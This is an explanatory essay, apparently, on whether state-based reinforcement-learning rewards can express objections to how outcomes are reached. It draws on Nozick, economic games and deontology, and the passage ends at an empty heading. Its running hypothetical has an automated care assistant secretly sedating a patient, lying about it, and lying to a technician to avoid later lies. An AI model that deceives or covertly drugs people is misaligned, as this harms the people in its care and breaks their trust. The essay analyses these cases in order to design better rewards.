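# Can state-based reward functions capture human objections to how outcomes are reached?

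## What is a state-based reward, and what is an objection to process?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer uses the reward to state the goal, such as by giving plus one for winning a game of chess and minus one for losing. Most work in the field uses a state-based reward, or Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of the world, the action the agent takes there and the state that comes next. A process objection is an objection to how an outcome came about, not merely to the outcome itself. For example, a patient who slept well may still object when she learns that somebody secretly gave her a sleeping pill.

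The assumption that a reward can express any goal is called the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the signal being reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences satisfy the hypothesis, without affirming or refuting it. Sutton and Andrew Barto repeat the hypothesis in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They also advise there that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", which seems to exclude process altogether.

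Their reason is practical, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when that loses the game. But their own examples include penalties for a robot arm that moves jerkily and for a robot that bumps into things or gets yelled at. So the advice is best read as a warning against rewarding things that are only means to a goal. A patient who objects to being secretly drugged to make her sleep is stating something she wants in addition to sleep, rather than a means of getting it.

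### Rewards, returns and a sedative

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a probability distribution over several), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state given the current state and action), a reward, and a discount factor. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) separate the first four items, the environment, from the last two, the objective. That separation is useful here because the question is what objectives one can write down for a given environment.

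A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here s₀ is the starting state, a₀ is the first action, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When chance affects the trajectory, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories its policy might produce.

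Suppose an automated care assistant looks after a patient who is awake and anxious one evening. It can talk with her until she falls asleep, or it can put a sedative in her tea without telling her. Either way, she sleeps through the night and wakes equally rested, with no drug left in her blood. The example assumes the sedative has no side effects because, if it gave her a headache, her objection would be to the outcome rather than the process.

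Let waking rested be worth 10, and let γ be 0.9. The evening is step 0, the night step 1 and the morning step 2, so the 10 counts for 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 on both trajectories. If nothing else earns or costs anything, the two returns are equal. Whether they come apart depends on what else the reward covers and on what the state records:

| Reward | Return, talking | Return, sedative |
| --- | --- | --- |
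| 10 for waking rested, nothing else | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| The same, and −4 for a night state with the drug in her blood | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| The same again, but the night state records only "asleep" | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 10 for waking rested, and −4 for the act of dosing the tea | 8.1 | 4.1 |

With a state-based reward, the agent collects reward at every step, not only at the end, so the reward can penalise drugging for as long as the state records it. In the row with 4.5, the drugged night subtracts 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the sum, even though the final state is identical.

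A designer who wanted to stay with state-based rewards might hope that a well-built state would always hold the relevant facts. The textbook definition gives no such guarantee. Sutton and Barto require of a Markov state that it include every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. A drug that has left the blood makes none. A morning state without any trace of it is therefore a perfectly good state for predicting what happens next, and it is still missing the fact that the patient would complain about. (One can write that fact into the state by hand, which brings costs of its own.)

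Types of reward can be ordered by how much information they can depend on. The most limited type depends only on the final state. A state-only reward R(s) assigns a number to every state along the way, and a full state-based reward R(s, a, s′) can also depend on the action and the next state. A history-based reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Reward machines, which are small automata that store a bounded summary of events, fall between full state-based and history-based rewards.

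The next morning, the patient asks how she got to sleep, and the assistant can either tell her that she needed no medicine or say nothing. The answer is true and welcome after a night of talking, but it is a lie after the sedative. The morning state and the action are the same in both cases, so a state-based reward must assign the answer the same number. Any number that makes the true answer better than silence also makes the lie better than silence. A history-based reward can assign the answer +1 after the talking and −5 after the sedative.

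Bowling and colleagues give a general recipe for such rewards. They assign a utility to every possible history and set the reward for each new step to the resulting change in utility, r = u(history with the step) − u(history without it). Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history, so the recipe works for any utility over histories. But they note that computing the reward can require a complete memory of the past. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very rapidly with their length.

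### Five kinds of process objection

The complaints the patient might have about her night fall into five kinds, according to the information a reward would need as input.

1. Objections to an act that is visible at the time. She minds the assistant dosing her tea. A state-based reward can register this, provided that the list of actions distinguishes dosed tea from plain tea.
2. Objections to what follows, given an earlier act. She minds hearing that she needed no medicine, because she had in fact had some. The words are innocent without the past.
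3. Objections to what could or would have happened. She would have refused the sedative if the assistant had asked. Or she could not have woken if the fire alarm had gone off, though it never did.
4. Objections to a pattern across cases. The assistant wakes one ward at six and another at seven. Nobody minds six and nobody minds seven, but the patients mind the difference in treatment.
5. Objections whose judge has changed in the process. After a month of nightly sedatives the patient has grown placid, and when somebody asks her about the arrangement she approves of it.

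A single episode can draw several of these complaints at once, because the categories sort complaints rather than episodes. The same hidden pill can be objectionable as an act, as the background to a lie, and as something she would have refused.

Unlike complaints about the past, complaints about what could have happened cannot be settled by any record of events, however complete. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, borrow a distinction from philosophy between categorical facts, about what is the case, and modal facts, about what must be, might have been or cannot be. Their example of a modal instruction is that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. The agent can follow this instruction without ever going back. To score compliance with such an instruction directly, they define a reward that takes the environment's transition probabilities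 as an input, along with the state and the action. That would cover the fire alarm, but the refusal the patient never had a chance to give also requires a model of how she would have answered.

Even a reward that depends on the full history can fail to capture an objection to a pattern across cases. If the objection is to an actual tally, such as how many patients the assistant drugged last year, a long enough history contains it. If the objection is to the probabilities with which the assistant acts, history may not be enough. Suppose a hospital wants the assistant to choose talking with a probability p of at least one half and sees no further benefit in a higher p. With the returns of 8.1 and 4.5 from the table, the expected return is 4.5 + 3.6p, which is 6.3 when p is one half and 7.2 when p is three quarters. The reward scores the second policy higher, although the hospital considers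 the two equally good. Changing the returns would not fix this, because an average over trajectories is always linear in p, while the hospital's preference is a step function. Subramani and colleagues prove the general result that no function that scores trajectories one by one can express a threshold of this kind.

Abel and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it moves in the same direction from every cell. No state-based reward ranks the four consistent policies above all the others, at least when the state records only the agent's position. The example of the two wards with different waking times has the same structure.

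A different problem arises when the judge has been partly shaped by what she is judging. The reward depends on her verdicts, so it might be wrong even if it has all the right inputs.

### What counts as expressing a preference

A reward of 10 has no meaning by itself, since doubling every number in the table above would leave the assistant with the same reason to talk. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare reward numbers to the syntax of a language and the preferences they stand for to its meaning. Whether a reward "captures" an objection therefore depends on whether it produces the right ranking, and three standards are in use for judging that.

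The weakest requirement is only that the right policy be optimal. Skalse and Abate point out that this makes the problem rather trivial. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some state-based reward makes that policy optimal. In the sedative case, almost any penalty is enough. If the penalty for the drugged night is 0.01 instead of 4, talking returns 8.1 and the sedative returns 8.091, so talking is optimal.

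A stricter standard requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Add a third option, in which the assistant does nothing, the patient lies awake and her tired morning is worth 6, for a return of 4.86. Suppose she would rather have the bad night than the hidden drug. With a penalty of 0.01, talking still ranks first, but the sedative (8.091) ranks far above doing nothing (4.86). With a penalty of 4, the sedative's return falls to 4.5, so all three options are in the right order. The full order matters because trained agents are seldom optimal. If the assistant never becomes good at talking, the order of the remaining options decides what it does. For this reason, Skalse and Abate use the policy ordering as their standard, as do Subramani and colleagues.

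The lie in the morning shows how much the two standards can differ. If the answer "you needed no medicine" gets a reward of 1 and the drugged night keeps its reward of 4, the best policy is to talk and afterwards give that answer truthfully, which is just what the patient wants. Yet among the policies that use the sedative, lying about it returns 5.31 and silence only 4.5. This is a problem for someone who expects the assistant to fall short of the best policy, but not for someone who only needs the best policy to be correct.

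The remaining standard ranks trajectories, the individual runs of events, by their returns. A ranking of trajectories does not determine a ranking of policies, or the reverse. If the penalty for the drugged night rises from 4 to 8, the sedative's return falls to 0.9, but talking still ranks first, lying awake second and the drug third. A policy that flips a fair coin between talking and the sedative does change rank. Its expected return is 6.3 under the smaller penalty and 4.5 under the larger one, so it goes from better to worse than lying awake for certain, which returns 4.86. We therefore cannot tell from a person's ranking of nights which gambles over nights she would accept.

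Abel and colleagues study versions of all three, widening the first from a single best policy to a set of acceptable ones. For each version, they prove that no state-based reward can capture certain preferences in some environments. Below, a reward expresses a preference when its returns rank policies or trajectories as the preference does, which is a stricter requirement than making one policy optimal.

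### Rewards learned from people

Designers often do not write the reward themselves. A reward learner infers it from what people do or say. Given demonstrations, it can use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that the demonstrator's behaviour would maximise. Given comparisons, it usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the prevalent approach, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begins the chapter on reward modelling with it. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

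P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Two options with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen, and the larger the gap, the more likely people are to choose the one with the higher total. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where a difference in rating points predicts how often one player beats another. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and training adjusted it until the rewards, summed without discounting, predicted the answers as well as possible, while the agent learned to maximise the same predicted reward. Summed this way, a night of talking totals 10 and a night with the sedative totals 10 − 4 = 6, so the model predicts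 that the patient will choose talking about 98 times in 100.

The learner can only choose from its reward class, the set of reward functions that its designers allow it to consider. Subramani and colleagues observe that many earlier reward models take a single transition as input and so assume a state-based reward. Christiano and colleagues used the current observation and action for the robots and the last four observations for Atari, and they note in a footnote that a network with memory could take the whole sequence. The choice of class limits what the learner can learn from people's answers. If every reward in the class gives the two nights the same total, the formula gives each night a 50% chance of being preferred, however often the patient says that she would rather have talked.

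## Do people object to the process itself, or only to its results?

A reward function that gives the two nights the same reward does no harm if people care only about results. It is reasonable to think they do, since lies usually lead others into bad decisions, secret drugging usually carries medical risks, and someone who gets away with either is likely to try it again. On this outcome reading, people dislike lies because of what lies tend to cause, and a designer who described outcomes in enough detail would not need to add anything about process. On the process reading, some people would object even if every consequence were the same.

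Bad processes and bad results tend to occur together, so everyday complaints rarely show whether people object to the process itself or only to its results. Telling these apart requires thought experiments and laboratory games that change the process while keeping the results fixed.

### Nozick on history and experience

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known statement of the process reading in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under an end-state principle, whether a distribution of property is just depends only on who holds how much, while under a historical principle it depends on how they came to hold it. If Ann has $100 that used to be Bob's, the distribution is equally just under an end-state principle whether Bob gave her the money or she stole it. In Nozick's own example, a million basketball fans each willingly pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which leaves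 him $250,000 richer. Nozick argued that if the earlier distribution was just, the new one is just too, however unequal, because of how it arose.

An end-state principle resembles a reward that depends only on the final state, while a historical principle also depends on how that state was reached. Nozick makes a strong case that people judge property historically, but he does not settle why. Someone who thinks people object only to results can reply that theft makes everyone poorer and more fearful in the long run, and that historical judgements are a shorthand for these effects.

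In the same book, Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was all really happening. He expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. If he was right, the patient who never learns about her sedative might still have something to object to.

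However, floating in a tank is part of the current state, so a reward function that depends only on the current state could penalise it. Someone who refuses the experience machine may count real friends and real novels as better outcomes than imaginary ones. The refusal is therefore evidence against the view that only feelings matter, but it is little evidence about whether people object to the process itself.

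Even that evidence is weaker than it once seemed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a revisionist trend that has undermined confidence in the argument. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario. But in 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard had reversed the scenario. He told participants that their lives so far were a simulation and asked whether they wanted to leave it. In one version they would wake up in a prison, and only 3 of 24 chose reality, but this proves little by itself because prison is a bad outcome on anyone's account. In another version, De Brigard stressed only that life outside would be quite unlike the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

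People who strongly valued contact with reality should choose it whether they start in the real world or in a simulation. De Brigard attributes people's choices to status quo bias, an unwarranted preference for things to remain as they are, and, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), also to risk aversion. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that the samples were small and that the original and reversed scenarios treat the participant's relationships differently. Weijers accepts that this may exaggerate the bias but thinks a real effect remains.

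To remove the bias, Weijers asked students to judge what a stranger, Boris, should do after learning that he has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. In a 2011 version, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should connect, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when the scenario did not balance his past. In the 2011 version, people in the machine also still make autonomous decisions, which removes one reason to refuse. Weijers concludes that such a scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. That seems right, since sizeable groups favored each choice.

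### Identical offers, different responses

Laboratory games with real money are better suited to the question because the experimenter can fix the payoffs exactly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose only between an 8/2 split, in which the proposer keeps 8, and one alternative, which varied across games. Responders rejected 8/2 in 44% of cases when the alternative was 5/5 and in 27% when it was 2/8, as Falk and Fischbacher (2006) report in *A theory of reciprocity*. In both games, a responder offered 8/2 faced the same choice between 2 and nothing.

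Falk and Fischbacher also asked 111 students in Zurich to rate the kindness of splits of 10 Swiss francs on a scale from −100 to +100. The average rating of the same 8/2 split depended heavily on what else the proposer could have done:

| What the proposer could have offered instead of 8/2 | Average kindness of 8/2 |
| --- | --- |
| Any split, from keeping everything to giving everything | −71.9 |
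| Only 2/8 | −47.7 |
| Nothing else | −31.5 |
| Only splits that were no friendlier | −9.1 |

The ratings changed with the other offer the proposer could have made, whereas someone who cared only about who ended up with what would give the same rating in every row. So the complaint is partly about what could have happened, like the patient's complaint about the fire alarm. The rating is still −31.5 when the proposer had no choice, so people also disliked the unequal result itself.

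A proposer's choice also reveals something about the proposer, and responders may have been reacting to that. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, removed the choice in half of their sessions. Each of two players, A and B, began with 12 points, worth a Swiss franc each. A's move could take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter tripled any points given. B could then reward A by handing over points or sanction A by spending them, and each point spent on a sanction took three from A. In one group of 66 people, A decided. In another group of 46, the experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine A's move. The odds matched the choices people had made in an earlier experiment, and every B saw those odds, so B had no reason to expect the dice to be less fair than a person.

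When A chose to take 6 points, B's sanctions cost A 8.09 points on average. When the dice took the same 6 points, they cost A 1.43. Gifts showed a similar gap, with an average reward of 6.55 for a chosen gift of 6 points and 1.39 for a random one. Nobody in the first group behaved in a purely selfish way, compared with 30% of the second. Falk and colleagues also estimated how strongly B responded to each additional point that A gave or took. The effect on A's payoff was about 0.3 points when dice decided and about 1.2 when A decided, so roughly a quarter of the response was to the result alone. (The estimate for the dice is only weakly significant.)

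This rules out any account on which B cares only about the final distribution of money, but B might still care about other consequences. B might punish A to teach A a lesson, which would be pointless when dice made the choice. The players met only once, so B could not gain from the lesson, but strangers whom A met later might.

### Punishing a lie that cost nothing

None of these games involved deception. The closest laboratory match to the patient's complaint is a Berkeley experiment reported in *Truth or Consequences* (Brandts and Charness, 2003). A sender first gave a receiver a nonbinding message saying which of two moves, one fair and one selfish, she intended to make. Both then moved at the same time. The receiver could opt out, which gave each player 2 units. If he stayed in, the fair move gave the sender 6 units and the receiver 9, while the selfish move gave them 12 and 3. After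 a selfish move, he could give up 1 of his 3 units to cut the sender from 12 to 2. A unit was worth $1.50, so punishment cost him $1.50 and the sender $15.

A receiver could thus arrive at 12 and 3 after an honest warning or after a lie. The lie did not take away any of his options. If he had known the truth, he could have opted out and left both players with 2, but he could still get that result by punishing afterwards. The lie also had little effect on what receivers did, since at least 92% made the normal move whichever message they heard.

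The experiment involved 212 people, and no two met more than once. In some sessions receivers had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible move, and in the rest they responded to the move itself:

| | Punished a selfish move after a lie | Punished a selfish move after an honest warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decided in advance | 19 of 69 (28%) | 5 of 40 (12%) |
| Responded to the actual move | 9 of 16 (56%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |

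In both cases deception more than doubled the rate of punishment. The groups are small, and with all the sessions pooled the difference is significant at the 4% level on a two-sided test. Brandts and Charness point out that the leading fairness models of the time could not predict this difference, and that even the models that include intentions could not, because they measure a person's intentions by the payoffs her choices make possible.

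Disappointment may explain part of the effect. A receiver who expects 9 and gets 3 is more disappointed than one who expected 3 all along, and disappointment is a result, even though the payoffs don't include it. Punishment was about twice as common when receivers responded to an actual move as when they decided in advance, which suggests that emotion played a role. But receivers who decided in advance still set a harsher response to a lie, even though they did not yet know that anyone had lied to them. They may have been anticipating their disappointment, but a more natural explanation is that they thought a liar deserved worse.

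People are also reluctant to lie, as Uri Gneezy showed in 2005. In one of his games, the sender knew that option A paid her $5 and the receiver $15, while option B paid her $15 and the receiver $5. The receiver chose an option knowing only the sender's message about which was better for him. About 52% of senders lied. When other participants chose between the same two options directly, with an 80% chance that their choice would take effect, 90% took the $15 for themselves. Many people were willing to take the money but not to lie for it. Results also mattered. When a lie gained the sender $1, 36% lied if it cost the receiver $1, but 17% lied if it cost him $10.

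### Fair procedures and procedural utility

People sometimes object to how a decision was made even when nobody lied or cheated. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied bargaining games in which a lottery could determine the split. Participants found a lottery with equal chances about as acceptable as an equal split, although the winner got much more than the loser. Bolton and colleagues conclude that fairness of procedure is distinct from fairness of allocation, though linked to it.

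People's acceptance of the lottery shows that they look beyond the final split. They may still care only about outcomes in a wider sense, because a fair lottery gives both players the same expected payoff, and someone who wanted equal expected payoffs would accept it too. A designer cannot tell from a single draw whether the lottery was fair, so a complaint that it was unfair belongs with objections to a pattern across cases.

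The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer use the term procedural utility for the well-being people get from how things happen, apart from the results. Much of their evidence comes from surveys. Self-employed people tend to be more satisfied with their work than employees with similar incomes and hours, which the economists attribute to not having a boss. People in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy report being happier, and the difference is smaller for foreign residents, who live under the same laws but cannot vote. Outcomes could still explain both findings. The self-employed may have more interesting jobs. The Swiss comparison is more useful because it holds the laws fixed, but foreigners differ from citizens in other ways, and the same laws may serve them less well.

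Random assignment helps separate objections to a process from objections to its results, but not always enough. Brandts and Charness cite a 1993 study by Kitzmann and Emery in which separating couples were randomly assigned to mediation or court to settle custody of their children. The mother won physical custody in nearly every case, yet fathers were far more satisfied with mediation. Perhaps they valued having a say, but mediation may also have left them on better terms with the mother, which would be an outcome. Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald go further in *Decision-Making Procedures* by combining a formal theory with a field experiment. In their model, how an employer allocates the less attractive jobs among its workers is crucial.

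### Habits, secrets and prices

One-off games cannot refute one version of the outcome reading. People may have learned to punish liars because doing so benefits them in ordinary life, where they meet the same people again, and may carry the habit into a laboratory where it doesn't. Even if the objection began this way, people would still have it, and a reward meant to match their preferences would have to include it. The habit matters more to a designer who wants to capture what people would prefer on reflection, since someone who recognised it as a habit might give it up. The receivers who decided in advance had some time to reflect, and they punished less often than the others but still distinguished between a lie and an honest warning.

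A larger gap in the evidence is that little of it covers processes people never find out about. In the bargaining and deception games, responders knew how the outcome had come about, or decided what to do if it came about that way, whereas the patient never learns of the sedative. Only the experience machine bears on cases like hers, and people's answers to it are divided. Asking people directly may not help either. Weijers reports that people without training in philosophy confidently say whether an event they never experience could make their lives worse, but often contradict themselves when asked about an insult behind their backs.

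The games also measure only roughly how much people mind. Seven of the 16 receivers who responded to an actual lie chose not to punish it, although punishing it would have cost them only $1.50. Some may not have objected at all. Others may have objected but been unwilling to destroy $15 of someone else's money, or may have thought that a lie over such a small sum was not worth paying $1.50 to punish.

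## Is a penalty for lying the same as a prohibition?

Many people in the laboratory games treated lying as a drawback that a large enough gain could outweigh. Fewer of Gneezy's senders lied when the lie cost the receiver more money. A state-based reward similarly subtracts an amount for each lie, which the agent weighs against what the lie would gain. But a patient who says the assistant must not lie to her probably doesn't mean that it may lie whenever the gain is large enough.

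Suppose the state includes the patient's medical chart, so that the state and the action alone show whether a statement about her health is a lie. If honesty were the only goal, a reward for it would be easy to write. Skalse and Abate give a general method that lists the acceptable actions in each state and assigns a reward of 0 to those actions and −1 to all others. A policy that takes only listed actions collects 0, and any other policy collects less. If the listed actions are the honest ones, the optimal policies are those that never lie. If the list contains only one action per state, the only optimal policy is the one that takes those actions, so it is easy to make a single chosen policy optimal.

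However, a designer who could list the best action in every state would not need reinforcement learning. A designer could more realistically list only the lies and add a separate reward for being helpful. The penalty for a lie then has to outweigh the reward for the help that the lie would bring.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the patient asks whether her new tablets have side effects, and the chart lists some mild ones. If the assistant says there are none, she will take a tablet on each of the next n days, and each of those days is worth 2. If it tells her the truth, she will refuse the tablets, which is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the lie gains

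2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ) = 18 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Telling the truth is better only if the penalty exceeds this amount, which is 9.4 for a seven-day course of tablets and 10.3 for an eight-day course. A penalty of 10 therefore deters the lie about the seven-day course but not the lie about the eight-day course, although the patient presumably objects to both equally.

A designer can choose a penalty large enough for the worst case. If the reward at each step, excluding the penalty, is always between 0 and 2, a lie can gain at most 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99. Any penalty above this bound is enough to deter lying in every environment where the assistant always has an honest option. A delayed penalty must be larger. If γ = 0.9 and the penalty arrives only when the patient reads her chart 20 days later, it counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its nominal size, so it must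 be about eight times as large.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a large enough finite penalty can keep an optimal agent out of states it must never enter. They assume that the agent starts where it can still avoid failure, and that once failure becomes unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time. Under these conditions, every optimal policy avoids failure and otherwise does the task as well as possible. The penalty they derive depends on the rewards, the discount and the environment, and grows exponentially with the time that failure can take to happen.

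Designers often cannot calculate the minimum penalty, so they guess. Some systems for scheduling bridge repairs subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for going over budget, and *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) warns that such systems can still learn to overspend unless designers tune the penalty carefully. Guessing high is safer in theory, because a larger penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, but Massiani and colleagues note that in practice it may discourage the agent from exploring.

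### One lie now or two later

These guarantees fail when every option open to the agent involves lying. Suppose a nurse has mistakenly scheduled the assistant to tell the patient on each of the next two days that her test was clear, when it was not. The assistant will have no way to stop the messages on those days. Today it can get a technician to delete them, but only by falsely telling him that a doctor has approved the change. Assume that each scheduled message would count as a lie by the assistant.

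If each lie carries a penalty of 1, lying to the technician today incurs a penalty of 1, while refusing to lie incurs 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the assistant lies. A larger penalty makes no difference. At 1,000 per lie, the totals are 1,000 and 1,710, and the assistant still lies.

Nozick discussed a similar trade between people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He called the view that one should minimise the total number of rights violations "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* explains that this view would allow someone to punish a person known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. Nozick held that rights are instead side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) describes his view as being that no person should be a tool for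 other people's purposes.

Side constraints give rise to the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Scheffler (1985) describes a restriction that it is sometimes wrong to break even when breaking it would minimise the total number of violations and have no other morally relevant consequences. This seems odd because, if violations are so objectionable, fewer of them should be better. A common answer is that the restriction applies to each person separately, so it requires you to refrain from killing rather than to minimise killing overall.

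A state-based reward can capture that answer. The designer can apply the penalty only to the assistant's own false statements, so that the assistant has no reason to lie in order to stop two nurses from lying. This choice matches the side constraint in the mob case. If the penalty instead applied to any state in which somebody has deceived the patient, the assistant would have a reason to tell that lie.

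The scheduled messages are harder because all three lies are the assistant's own. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* points out that the common answer gives no guidance to an agent who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. It proposes a restriction that is relative to the time of action as well as to the agent. Steuwer's *Constraints, you and your victims* also defends the view that an agent may not commit one violation even to reduce the total number of her own, and bases it on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims.

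Philosophers disagree about what a prohibition requires. In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton (2020) imagines that Sylvia must break either one promise now or two next week. Both options violate the rule "never break promises". If her rule is to minimise her own promise-breaking overall, she should break one now. If it is to minimise her promise-breaking at each moment, she should keep today's promise and break the other two later. Hammerton argues that a rule that forbids every option can't help someone who needs advice, and concludes that constraints must be rules that minimise something. A penalty per lie works much like minimising one's own promise-breaking overall, except that discounting makes later lies count less. So the assistant that lies to the technician is following one respectable reading of the prohibition, though probably not the one the technician would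 choose.

A designer who wants the assistant to refuse has two obvious options, both with drawbacks. One is to lower the discount factor, γ. When γ is 0.5 or less, the penalties for later lies can never add up to more than the penalty for one lie now, because γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is at most 1. But with γ = 0.5, the 10 points for waking rested two steps later are worth only 2.5 instead of 8.1, so the assistant becomes too short-sighted to be much use.

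The other option is to give no penalty for a lie when no honest action is available. Refusing then carries no penalty, so the assistant refuses. But it could also schedule false messages itself and receive no penalty when they go out. Hammerton discusses someone who sets up a computer program that will steal money and that he cannot later turn off, and argues that the wrong act is setting it up. A designer could likewise penalise scheduling the messages, but would need to know in advance which acts lead to unavoidable lies.

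### Can honesty come before help?

A prohibition can also be stated as a priority. Policies that lie less rank higher, and helpfulness matters only when comparing policies that lie equally. This is called a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

Suppose the assistant can be honest and diligent, which provides 5 units of help, or honest and idle, which provides 0, or it can lie, which provides 8. A penalty p above 3 is enough to make honest diligence the best policy. Now consider a policy that lies with a small probability ε and is otherwise honest and diligent. Its expected score is

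5(1 − ε) + ε(8 − p) = 5 − ε(p − 3)

The priority rule ranks this policy below the honest idle policy for every ε above 0. But with a penalty of 1,000, it scores 5 − 997ε, which beats the idle policy's 0 whenever ε is below about 0.5%. Raising the penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it. The argument does not depend on what information the reward uses, so a history-based reward with finite returns has the same problem.

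Skalse and Abate prove a more general theorem. Suppose that a designer has several state-based rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, such as one for honesty and one for help, and ranks policies by some rule that looks only at their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ. If any single state-based reward produces the same ranking of policies, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often, after discounting, it takes each action in each state. A single reward that reproduces the rule must give two policies the same return whenever they are equal on each of the separate returns, and the only linear functions that do this are weighted sums of those returns (up to a constant). Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group and its members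 all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Honesty and help correspond to the members in this comparison.

Therefore, no state-based reward can express a lexicographic priority, except in degenerate cases where the rewards all rank policies in the same way, in exactly opposite ways or not at all. For example, if the most honest policies were always the most helpful, a designer could reward honesty alone.

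The same theorem rules out a reward function for "be as helpful as possible, subject to a limit on deception". This rule ranks policies that exceed the limit only by how much they deceive, and policies within it only by how much they help. A weighted sum instead trades help against deception at the same rate everywhere. Skalse and Abate again find only degenerate exceptions, such as a limit that every policy meets or that no policy can meet.

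### Setting a limit instead of a price

The usual remedy is a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the two quantities separate:

maximise J_help(π) subject to J_deception(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_help is its expected return from helping, J_deception is the expected discounted number of lies, and d is the limit. The designer chooses how much deception to tolerate instead of setting a penalty for each lie. Skalse and Abate report a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura that constrained problems are strictly more expressive than state-based rewards for separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

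Adding a fixed penalty to an ordinary reward can enforce a total ban that the agent is always able to obey, but it cannot reliably enforce a limit that allows some violations. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, an agent can take a safe action worth nothing or a risky action worth 1 that leads to failure, and the limit allows it to take the risky action with a probability of at most 10%. The best policy within the limit is to take the risk exactly 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent does best by always taking the risk, and with a penalty above 10, by never taking it. With a penalty of exactly 10, every probability scores the same.

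The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the underlying reason. With a single reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal, while a constrained problem may require the agent to randomise. Learning algorithms therefore often adjust the penalty during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) trains the agent on r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost being limited and λ is a learned penalty rate. A learned penalty does not always work better than a fixed one. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which penalty methods outperformed algorithms designed for constraints.

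A limit on average deception is still weaker than a prohibition. If d lets the assistant lie to one patient in ten, chosen at random, that patient has the same complaint as before. The blog post also notes that randomised decisions are hard to get accepted in many applications because they raise questions about accountability.

*Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) studies a stricter alternative, a constraint that must hold at every step. Removing lies from the available actions has the same effect, and a designer can also write "never lie" in temporal logic. But in the case of the scheduled messages, every policy open to the assistant includes a lie, so none satisfies such a ban. The designer would still have to decide what the assistant should do.

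### Prohibitions under risk

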